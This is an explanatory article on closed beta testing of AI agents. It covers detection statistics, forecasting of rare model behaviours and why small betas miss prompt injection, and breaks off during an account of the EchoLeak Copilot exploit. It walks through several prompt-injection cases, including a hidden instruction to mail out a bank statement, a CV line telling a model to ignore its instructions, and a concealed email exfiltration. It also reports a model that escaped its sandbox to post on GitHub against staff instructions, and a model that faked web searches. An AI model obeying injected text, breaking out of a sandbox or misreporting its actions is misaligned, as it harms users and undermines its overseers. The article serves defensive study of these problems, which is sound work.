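# Closed beta testing as a way to find safety defects in AI products before wide release

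## What is a closed beta, and which defects is it meant to find?

A closed beta is a period before a product's general release when only selected outside users can use it. Software companies have long run closed betas to find faults while few people depend on the product. AI developers now do the same with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent can open a web page, read a mailbox, fill in a form or pay a bill for its user.

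Suppose a company has built an agent that reads its users' email and spends their money, and it works well in the office. The company can release it to a thousand people for two months, or to several million next week. With a thousand users, any harm stays small and engineers can read most of the complaints. But a thousand people use the agent far less in total, so a fault that appears rarely, or only when a criminal looks for it, may stay hidden until after the launch. What the company can expect the small group to find depends on the kind of safety defect. A safety defect is any fault that can harm users or others, whether or not it takes an attacker to trigger it.

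### From office use to wide release

Testing usually begins with dogfooding, in which the developer's own staff use the unreleased product in their daily work. Meta's employees did this with Muse, the personal agent whose September 2026 launch The Straits Times covered in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. In a closed beta, people outside the company use the product for the first time. Some developers then publish a research preview, which they label as experimental. In a staged rollout, the company widens access in steps, by country, subscription plan or percentage of accounts, and can stop between steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the intervals between steps as time to watch for malicious use and research possible harms, which generally takes several weeks and sometimes years. At wide release, anyone in the intended market can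 use the product. Companies skip stages, merge them or run them in a different order.

The labels "beta" and "preview" don't show how many people a product reaches. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a browser extension to 1,000 subscribers and called it a research preview (*Piloting Claude for Chrome*). It later gave the extension to every subscriber on its Max plan and called that much larger release a beta (*Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was in "private beta" until November 2021. Yet by March of that year, VentureBeat reported, tens of thousands of developers were using it in more than 300 applications, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. What matters for finding defects is exposure, the amount of use in which a defect could appear, measured in tasks or user-days.

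### Beta testers, red teams, bounty hunters and auditors

Companies often mention a closed beta alongside three other ways of looking for faults. The four methods differ in who looks and why.

| | Who takes part | Their task | What the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed beta | Invited or selected users | Use the product for their own purposes and report what goes wrong | Usually nothing; the testers may even be paying customers |
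| Red teaming | Staff, contractors or attack programs | Make the system fail on purpose | Working time |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers, by invitation (private) or without one (public) | Find a flaw and prove it | Each accepted report |
| Audit | An outside body with no stake in the launch | Examine the product against a standard or a set of questions | The examination, whatever its result |

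A beta tester only has to report what she noticed, for example that the agent did something odd with her calendar. That report would not earn a bounty. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes rewards for researchers who show a realistic attack path that could expose users' data. That takes skill and days of work, and few people would do it just to try a new product. OpenAI's red teams have spent thousands of hours on prompt injection alone, an attack in which an AI system reads text as data but follows it as an instruction.

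Beta testers are less independent than auditors because the developer chooses them and can drop them, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised this problem and proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that people could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

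A developer may limit access to keep a capability away from people who would misuse it, rather than to find defects. Such a restriction lasts as long as the danger does, whereas a closed beta should end when the product is ready. GPT-3 was under both kinds of limit at once. OpenAI (2020) reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, and cut off uses such as harassment and spam. A company wants trustworthy users when it is trying to prevent misuse, but to find defects it wants users who resemble the later market, including careless ones. For its browser pilot, Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose own set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, which was considerate towards the testers but made the group less like the public.

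### Three classes of defect

Whether a closed beta can find a defect depends on what triggers it. Ordinary software flaws lie in the conventional code around the model. For example, a server might fail to verify a user's identity, so that someone who clicks an old link opens a stranger's mailbox. Attackers exploit such flaws, but testers can also find them by accident. The same steps usually trigger the flaw again, so an engineer with a good report can reproduce and fix it.

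Misbehaviour without an attacker is harder to identify. The code works and nobody means any harm, yet the model does something its user did not want. For example, an agent asked to draft a reply to a client might send the email without approval. Given the same request again, it may behave correctly, because a model's output varies from run to run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case from internal use. Staff had told a model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to cut it off from the outside, and then posted on GitHub.

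Other flaws stay hidden until an attacker writes an input that triggers them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The system could process honest CVs for years without revealing this weakness.

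### How prompt injection works

In one example of the attack, a user asks an agent with access to their mailbox to summarise a web page about holiday flats. The page's owner has added a paragraph, in white letters on a white background, instructing the agent to find the newest bank statement in the mailbox and send it to a given address before summarising the page.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the user's request. The model responds with a call to the tool that fetches web pages. The software fetches the page and adds its text to the prompt, including the hidden paragraph, because white text is still readable to a program. The model then continues from the whole prompt. If it treats the hidden paragraph as part of its task, it calls the tools to search the mailbox and then send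 the statement. The software executes both calls because they are well formed and the user did grant access to her mail. Finally, the model writes an accurate summary of the page about holiday flats, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that plant instructions in material the victim's agent reads, so that the attacker never deals with the agent directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, which people were already using. Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on that page that were invisible to the user affected the chatbot. An attacker could also send the instructions by email, plant them in a code repository or hide them in an image.

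Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers have largely fixed. An attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input arrives, so the database treats the input only as a value. This works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur. The paper treats prompt injection as the latest form of an old type of vulnerability. David C thinks this comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equally clean fix. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far, and he doubts that anyone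 will eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

Developers label the parts of a prompt, for instance as the user's words or as the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models internally represent the source of a passage, and found that they rely more on its style than on these labels. Models therefore treat a command on a web page as the user's if it reads like a user's request. Attacks that planted forged passages in the style of a model's own reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, from baselines near zero.

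Training and filters can lower such figures, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics. Even if an agent perfectly separated instructions from data, a page could still supply a false detail, such as an attacker's account number, which the agent would then use in a payment its user did order. An agent can also confuse data with instructions when no attacker is involved. In OpenAI's GitHub incident, the model had one instruction from its user and a conflicting one from a public document, and it followed the document.

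### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Limited release of language models as a safety measure goes back at least to GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model out of concern about malicious uses and published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), justified the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research organisations used that time, OpenAI reported in August 2019. Cornell University, for instance, studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. MIT Technology Review reported that some people called the withholding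 a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the delay achieved less than it seemed to. The staged release was not a closed beta, because OpenAI limited only the size of the model and anyone could download each version.

OpenAI limited who could use GPT-3 when it released the model in June 2020. It kept the model on its own servers, gave customers access through a programming interface, and began with a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported an initial term of two months. The waiting list lasted until November 2021, when OpenAI credited its removal to progress with safeguards. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company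 learned in between. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but they also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They had capped the length of generated texts to hinder disinformation, until a pilot study of longer texts showed that the cap had little effect on rule violations. This is decent evidence that developers can learn things from a product's use that they miss in prior analysis, though it comes from the company itself and concerns misuse by customers more than defects that harm them.

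### The developers' case for a pilot

OpenAI turned this experience into a general doctrine called iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step, observing how people use them, and applying the lessons to the next. In February 2023 OpenAI argued for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" while the stakes were still fairly low. Two years later OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* claimed that deployment helps safety, and attributed the handling of GPT-2 to an older outlook that treated weak systems with too much caution. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the first-named author of the 2022 review, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that the post biases it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He has a point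 about the history, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied the effects of each, which is close to what it now recommends. The doctrine alone does not settle how many people should get a system first, since learning from real use is a reason for a launch to millions as well as for a pilot with a thousand.

Developers have argued for starting small with agents in particular. Anthropic wrote that internal testing "can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse in the real world", meaning the requests people make, the sites they visit and the forms malicious content takes. It wanted its pilot to show which protections worked, and it planned to train its models and its classifiers, the filters that flag suspicious text, on the attacks and unsafe behaviour the pilot uncovered.

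OpenAI made a similar argument in July 2026, after the GitHub incident and similar ones that its existing evaluations had missed. Because use was limited and monitored, the company could pause access, turn the failures into new tests, add a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restore access. When it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity.

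That experience came from dogfooding, with OpenAI's own staff as the users, but it still affected people outside the company. OpenAI closed the GitHub posting quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several record-setting entries drew on it. A developer can choose who operates an agent during a test but has much less control over who receives the agent's emails, payments and posts.

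Prompt injection fits the case for a pilot less well, because developers know about the weakness before the pilot begins. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog note with the same title as Anthropic's post, Simon Willison (2025) repeated his strong expectation that a browser extension which acts for its user "cannot be built safely". If he is right, testers can help a company learn which attacks get through and which defences reduce them, but their reports won't lead to a complete fix the way a report of a broken login check can.

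## How rare a defect can a small group of testers detect?

A closed beta's chance of revealing a defect that occurs at random, such as an agent occasionally sending a draft without approval, depends mostly on how many tasks the testers carry out. The same calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because they don't occur at random.

### The detection formula and the rule of three

Suppose a defect spoils a fraction p of all tasks, and the outcome of one task doesn't affect the others. The chance that n tasks all avoid the defect is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of occurrences. If np is 1, the defect has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once, and if np is 3, the chance is about 95%.

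In the earlier email agent example, a thousand testers each give the agent ten tasks a day for thirty days, for a total of 300,000 tasks. After the launch, 2.8 million people use the agent at the same rate, giving it 28 million tasks a day.

| How often the defect occurs | Expected occurrences in the beta | Chance of at least one | Failures per day after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10,000 | 30 | almost 100% | 2,800 |
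| 1 task in 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 280 |
| 1 task in 1 million | 0.3 | 26% | 28 |
| 1 task in 10 million | 0.03 | 3% | 3 |

The beta is good at detecting the defects in the first two rows but poor at detecting the others. A one-in-a-million defect will probably go undetected for the whole month, then harm 28 people on the first day of general use. The launched product handles as many tasks in about fifteen minutes as the beta did in thirty days.

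In practice the company doesn't know p. It knows that nobody saw a certain kind of failure during the beta, and it wants to know how common that failure could still be. The same formula gives the answer. A clean result has a probability of 5% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a failure doesn't occur in n tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the probability of a clean result would have been below 5%.

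For 300,000 clean tasks, the bound is 1 in 100,000, which still allows up to 280 failures a day after launch. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the company can't assume so from the beta. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean tasks, which is a month of work for ten thousand testers or ten months for a thousand. Ruling out more than one failure a day after launch would take 84 million clean tasks, which is 23 years of work for the original thousand testers.

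A single occurrence is also hard to interpret. If the agent makes a mistake once in 300,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000. After launch, that could mean anything from two failures a day to more than five hundred. Knowing that the defect exists is valuable, but the company can't yet tell whether it is common enough to justify postponing the launch.

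### Defects that nobody reports

An occurrence leads to a discovery only if the tester notices that something went wrong, suspects the product rather than herself, and writes to the company. The calculations so far have assumed that this always happens. If only a fraction q of occurrences leads to a report, the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−npq). With one occurrence in ten reported, the one-in-a-million defect has about a 3% chance of being reported, compared with its 26% chance of occurring. The bound from the rule of three also becomes ten times weaker, so a month without a complaint rules out only rates above 1 in 10,000, or 2,800 failures a day.

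One in ten is an assumption, and the true reporting rate depends on the defect. A tester will quickly notice if the agent pays a bill twice, but she may never learn that it sent someone else an outdated address, because the message goes to that person. Reporting is therefore likely to be lowest for harms to people outside the beta.

Testers also have little reason to make an effort for everyone else's benefit. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's analysis of systems whose protection depends on the sum of everybody's efforts. Each participant does less than would be best for the group, although reliability still rises with the number of participants. Companies may also not fix a defect as soon as someone reports it. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix a fault in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported it. If the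 company with the email agent waited for eight reports, and testers again reported one occurrence in ten, a defect would have to occur about once in every 3,750 tasks to reach that number during the beta.

A developer can raise q without asking more of its testers by automatically searching the agent's logs for signs of failure. This is probably the cheapest way to improve a small beta, since raising q from one tenth to nine tenths has the same effect as recruiting nine times as many testers. The search works for failures that engineers have thought of and can describe to a program, but somebody still has to notice the agent behaving oddly to catch a kind of failure they didn't foresee.

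### Why longer testing brings falling returns

A product's defects differ enormously in how often they occur. Ed Adams of IBM published the classic evidence for this in 1984, after examining every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used software products over several years. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, which group the faults by the average time one user would take to run into each of them. A thousand people using a product for thirty days add up to 82 years of use, so the formula also gives the chance that a fault in each class would appear in a beta of that size.

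| Average wait for one user | Share of all faults | Share of the failures users experience | Chance of appearing in 82 years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% | almost 100% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% | almost 100% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% | 99% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% | 81% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% | 41% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% | 15% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% | 5% |
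| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% | 2% |

The proportions hardly differed between the nine products, and about a third of the faults in each belonged to the rarest class. Cobb and Mills point out that the two rarest classes accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see, while the two most frequent classes accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and more than half of the failures.

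If an agent's faults followed this pattern, a thirty-day beta would reveal only about 17% of them, but these would be responsible for 86% of all failures. That is an excellent result for a month's work. A second month with the same testers would raise the figures to about 25% and 91%. It would uncover almost half as many faults again as the first month did, and yet prevent only another 5% of the failures, because the frequent faults have already gone. (An agent isn't a mainframe, and the calculation assumes that testers report everything, so only the shape of the result carries over.)

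For ordinary software, these figures are a reason to stop testing fairly early and fix the remaining defects when customers complain. The argument is weaker for safety defects, because Adams's classes record how often a failure happens but not how bad it is. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use may empty somebody's bank account, and 2.8 million users accumulate that much use in less than a day.

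Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained mathematically why large systems improve so slowly. If a single defect affects a proportion E of all tests, the probability that it survives t random tests is e^(−Et), which is one minus the probability of detecting it. This probability shrinks quickly as t grows, but the chance that the whole system fails the next test shrinks only as k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the program and the scope of the testing.

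After t tests, testers have found and engineers have removed most of the defects with rates well above 1/t. Defects with rates well below 1/t remain but rarely cause failures, so most of the remaining failures come from defects with rates around 1/t. As testing continues, 1/t falls, and there are always more defects with rates near the new value. Brady and colleagues find that, over a wide range, the number of defects with a given rate ε is k/ε, where k is a constant, so each tenfold range of rates contains about the same number of defects. Adding up ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) over all rates then gives a remaining failure rate of k/t. They report that this pattern agrees well with Adams's measurements.

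In the worked example, a second month of testing would cut the chance that a particular one-in-100,000 defect survives from 5% to 0.25%, but it would only halve the failure rate of the agent as a whole. Each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly the same number of defects, so the second batch takes ten times as much testing as the first, and the third takes a hundred times as much. Brady and colleagues also confirm a rule of thumb from safety engineering that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before one can expect it to run for 10,000 hours between failures, and add that it will usually do worse. Even if the agent does as well as this rule allows, after 300,000 test tasks with a repair after every failure it would still fail about once in 300,000 tasks, or 93 times a day after launch, because of defects that are individually too rare for the beta to find.

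In an extreme example from Anderson, a system has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, so the system fails about once every thousand hours. A tester who works for a million hours and removes every bug she meets will find about a thousand of them. The other 99.9% remain, and the failure rate barely changes. Anderson used the example to show why a large number of rare bugs favours attackers over defenders, but it applies equally to failures that occur by chance. It is unclear whether an AI agent resembles this system or IBM's. A language model's failures don't come from a list of separate bugs, and it can fail in as many ways as there are situations to misread, which suggests a long tail of rare failures.

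### Assumptions that fail for AI products

The formula assumes that the beta is a random sample of later use, that tasks are independent, and that the product does not change. None of these assumptions holds for an AI agent, and the resulting errors mostly make a beta with no observed defects look more reassuring than it is.

The developer chooses the testers, who tend to be people who like trying new software. Suppose the agent misreads appointments in one task in a thousand for families who share a calendar, and such families make up 1% of the later market. The rate over all users is then 1 in 100,000, and the beta would have a 95% chance of detecting the fault if its testers were typical. If no tester shares a calendar, the chance is zero, however long the beta lasts. Brady and colleagues describe the same effect in conventional software. A team that tests one part of a program intensively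 soon finds few new faults, but a second team with different habits then quickly finds several more. They recommend having different testers work at the same time instead of one after another. Anderson concludes that a large group of beta testers is useful partly because it is more likely to resemble the eventual users. A beta with a thousand carefully selected people loses some of this advantage, however hard they work.

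Tasks by the same person are also alike. A tester who asks for a summary of her inbox every morning carries out thirty tasks in a month but tests little more than one situation. If a defect depends entirely on the user's set-up, such as the combination of accounts she has linked, the beta's 300,000 tasks amount to only a thousand independent trials. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of users could then be affected, or 8,400 people after launch. Most defects fall between this case and the one in which every task is an independent trial, so the company does better to spread a fixed number of tasks across more testers.

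Finally, the product changes during testing. The company repairs faults, rewrites the standing instructions and may replace the model. If the final version has been in use for only the last ten days, only 100,000 tasks count towards its bound, which rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 33,000, or 840 failures a day. Repairs can also introduce new faults. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that the cause of most failures had been introduced during attempts to fix earlier ones. Developers of conventional software guard against this by automatically rerunning their old tests after each change. Rerunning a test once provides less evidence for a language model, because its output varies.

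A model's failure rates can change considerably between versions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations across several of the company's releases. Hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38 cases per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2. Rates also varied during a single model's deployment, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the difference between consecutive models, although the researchers note that changes to the system's instructions during that time complicate the comparison. The rate measured in a beta may therefore have changed by launch.

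### Forecasting from near misses

Two research teams have tried to learn more from a limited number of tasks than the formula allows, or to get more tasks without more testers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a request can produce a harmless output once and a harmful one another time. A request that went well in the beta may have had a 1% chance of going badly. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. A beta doesn't measure it, because each request is run once and recorded only as a success or failure.

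Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of m requests that resemble later use, and define the behaviour to look for.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request, either by running it many times and counting the bad outputs or, for a specific output, by reading its probability directly from the model.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
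4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests scoring higher.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and read off the elicitation probability that the worst of n requests should have.

Suppose, as an illustration, that in a sample of 1,000 requests the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in 10,000 and the top 0.1% above 1 in 1,000. −log p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method extends the line by assuming that −log p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 5.2 and then to 3.9. The worst request in 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 2%, twenty times that of the worst in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the assumption some support because it predicts that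 the tails of many different distributions have the same form.

The researchers use the extended line to calculate how many requests would produce the behaviour regularly, and how likely the behaviour is to occur at least once if each request runs once. They calculate this probability using the detection formula with a separate p for each request. It can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

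To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for each behaviour, made predictions from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the results from the larger set. In the main tests, they asked models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Overestimates are the safer error, because an underestimate may lead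 a developer to release a product it would otherwise have held back.

Another experiment comes closer to defects in ordinary use. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might give a sales or medical assistant, and had the model answer multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer under any set of instructions. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. These results are respectable, but choosing a multiple-choice answer is very different from doing something similar with a user's accounts, and the researchers doubt that the answers reflect behaviour in open-ended tasks.

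The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude. If that held for a beta of 300,000 tasks, the company could forecast up to 300 million tasks, or about eleven days of use after launch, but nobody has tested the method from such a starting point. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of requests but say that checking this directly would be too expensive. The forecast also depends on only ten requests, so the result can vary between samples, and a sample may be too small to contain any of the requests that dominate the extreme tail.

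The method is harder to apply to agents. Running 300,000 tasks a hundred times each takes 30 million runs, which is more than a full day's use of the launched product. The researchers suggest reducing the number of runs by dropping requests early when they are clearly not among the worst. An agent's failure may also depend on a long series of actions, and a company can't pay the same bill a hundred times to see how often the payment goes wrong. Most importantly, the method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample, so it partly makes up for a beta being small but doesn't correct for one that is unrepresentative.

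### Replaying earlier conversations

Williams and colleagues instead used a random sample of ChatGPT conversations that people had already had with an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. A program searched the results for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and automated graders counted the known kinds. After the release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model so that the researchers could compare their forecast with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

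Replaying conversations avoids a weakness of artificial tests, which models often recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests in each group. It mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, and the rates for replayed conversations were close to that. Like a beta, replayed conversations show how the model behaves in ordinary use, but no user is exposed to the result. There can also be far more of them than tasks in a beta, and a grader reads every one, which largely removes the problem of testers who don't report defects.

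When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the disallowed-content categories that OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

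But for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay as it had been under the previous model worked about as well on average. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it had no overall advantage on the statistical measure chosen in advance. Where rates had changed substantially, it was better in 8 of 11 comparisons. Developers most need a warning in those cases, but the sample is small, and they don't know beforehand which rates will change. Williams and colleagues registered a first version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, but they improved the simulation after the launch and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

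The largest error concerned what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute this to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, their search program, applied in retrospect, would have found this behaviour before it reached the public in GPT-5.1. At the real rate, the defect would occur about a hundred times in the worked example's beta, but quite possibly no tester would report it, because the answer might not look wrong.

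Larger samples can reveal rarer defects, but the formula still sets a limit. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the rule of three, a search that missed nothing could have excluded rates above about 1 in 230,000. The researchers assumed that their search would reliably find a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. That raised the threshold to about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. At 28 million tasks a day, a defect just below that rate could cause about 800 failures a day. They say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula, the chance of it appearing is about 10%. They propose replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the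 estimate for the oversampling, which would help with rare failures in recognisable situations.

Replaying past work is harder for agents because a developer has to reproduce the files, websites and accounts the agent would have found. Letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff, a second language model simulated the outside world. It had access to the original record, a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only connections to some services. Another model trying to pick out the real record from the simulated one did no better than chance. This is promising for coding, where a company can keep a copy of almost everything the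 agent touched, but it is harder to keep a copy of a shop's payment page or a stranger's reply to an email.

Better simulation can't solve the problem posed by new features. If the previous version of an agent could read bills but not pay them, no old conversation reaches the point where the new version must decide whether to pay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after such a change. A company launching its first agent has no earlier conversations to use. It could use public ones, but nobody has validated this for agents. Forecasts from an open collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data. Closed beta records are a more obvious source, and Jones and colleagues also suggest using small betas to build test sets. However, any forecast made from these records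 will reflect what the testers chose to do and will omit any kind of task that none of them tried.

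## Why do ordinary beta users miss prompt injection, and who finds it?

A weakness to prompt injection stays hidden until someone sends the agent hostile text, and hardly anyone in a closed beta has a reason to do that. The detection formula therefore doesn't apply, and adding testers or extending the beta does little to expose the weakness.

### Why attackers ignore a small group

Suppose the email agent from the worked example is meant for a market of 280 million mailboxes. A criminal writes an email that takes over the agent one time in a hundred and sends it to a million addresses at random. During the beta, three or four of those addresses belong to testers, so he has about a 3.5% chance of taking over at least one agent. After the launch, when 2.8 million people use the agent, the same mailing reaches 10,000 of them and takes over about a hundred agents, 2,800 times as many as he could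 expect during the beta.

The attacker also has to develop the email, which usually takes many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made about 31 attempts for every success. Someone outside a closed beta can't practise on the product like this, so restricting access protects the testers but also excludes the people most likely to find the flaw.

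A beta without incidents shows very little about how well the agent resists attacks. Suppose one task in a million exposes the agent to hostile text. In 300,000 tasks, there is a 74% chance that this never happens, and the beta would then have no incidents even if the agent obeyed every instruction it read. With ten times as many tasks, the agent would encounter about three attacks. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, the larger beta still has only a 3% chance of including a successful one. The number of attacks will also change after the launch, because attackers choose their targets partly by how many people use them.

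Testers can run into attacks written for other products. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against several families of models, so a web page aimed at a popular agent might also affect an unreleased one. An attacker may also target a particular tester, such as a journalist or a company director, even if the product has few users. A company can't count on either happening during a two-month beta.

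### What testers don't connect and don't see

Even if an attack reaches a tester, there may be little for it to steal. Anthropic asked for pilot users whose set-ups weren't sensitive. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends that users of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, run the agent in logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require access to their accounts. These precautions protect users but make a beta less informative. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to search a mailbox and no mailbox is connected, the attack fails even though the agent tried to obey. Unless someone examines the agent's attempted actions, the result looks the same as if the agent had ignored the instruction.

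A successful attack may also leave nothing for the tester to notice. In nearly all the scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a plausible summary and misses the deadline. Most agents keep a log that would show what happened, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

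Testers will report almost no attacks like this one, because a person who misses a deadline is unlikely to connect it with an advertisement she never opened. An automatic search of the logs may not help either, since the harmful action can resemble ordinary work, such as marking a message as read, which an assistant that sorts email does hundreds of times.

Finally, a beta only covers the connections that the product has at the time. Suppose the email agent can read a mailbox and a calendar. A hostile instruction can arrive through either and make the agent take data from either, which makes four combinations. If the company adds four more services after the launch, there are 36 combinations, and the testers never used 32 of them. Someone who can put text into a new service may be able to reach the user's old emails. The company may still see each addition as minor because the model and the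 rest of the product stay the same.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that can read their emails and the company files they can access. In 2023, Microsoft offered selected customers a paid early-access programme before general sale to businesses began that November. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot into their work by mid-2024. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal confidential information from a business using Copilot by sending an employee one email.

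The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question about her work, it retrieved the email and internal documents and treated the hidden text as instructions. It then put confidential details into a part of its answer that her software automatically tried to load from outside the company, and that request sent the details to the attacker.

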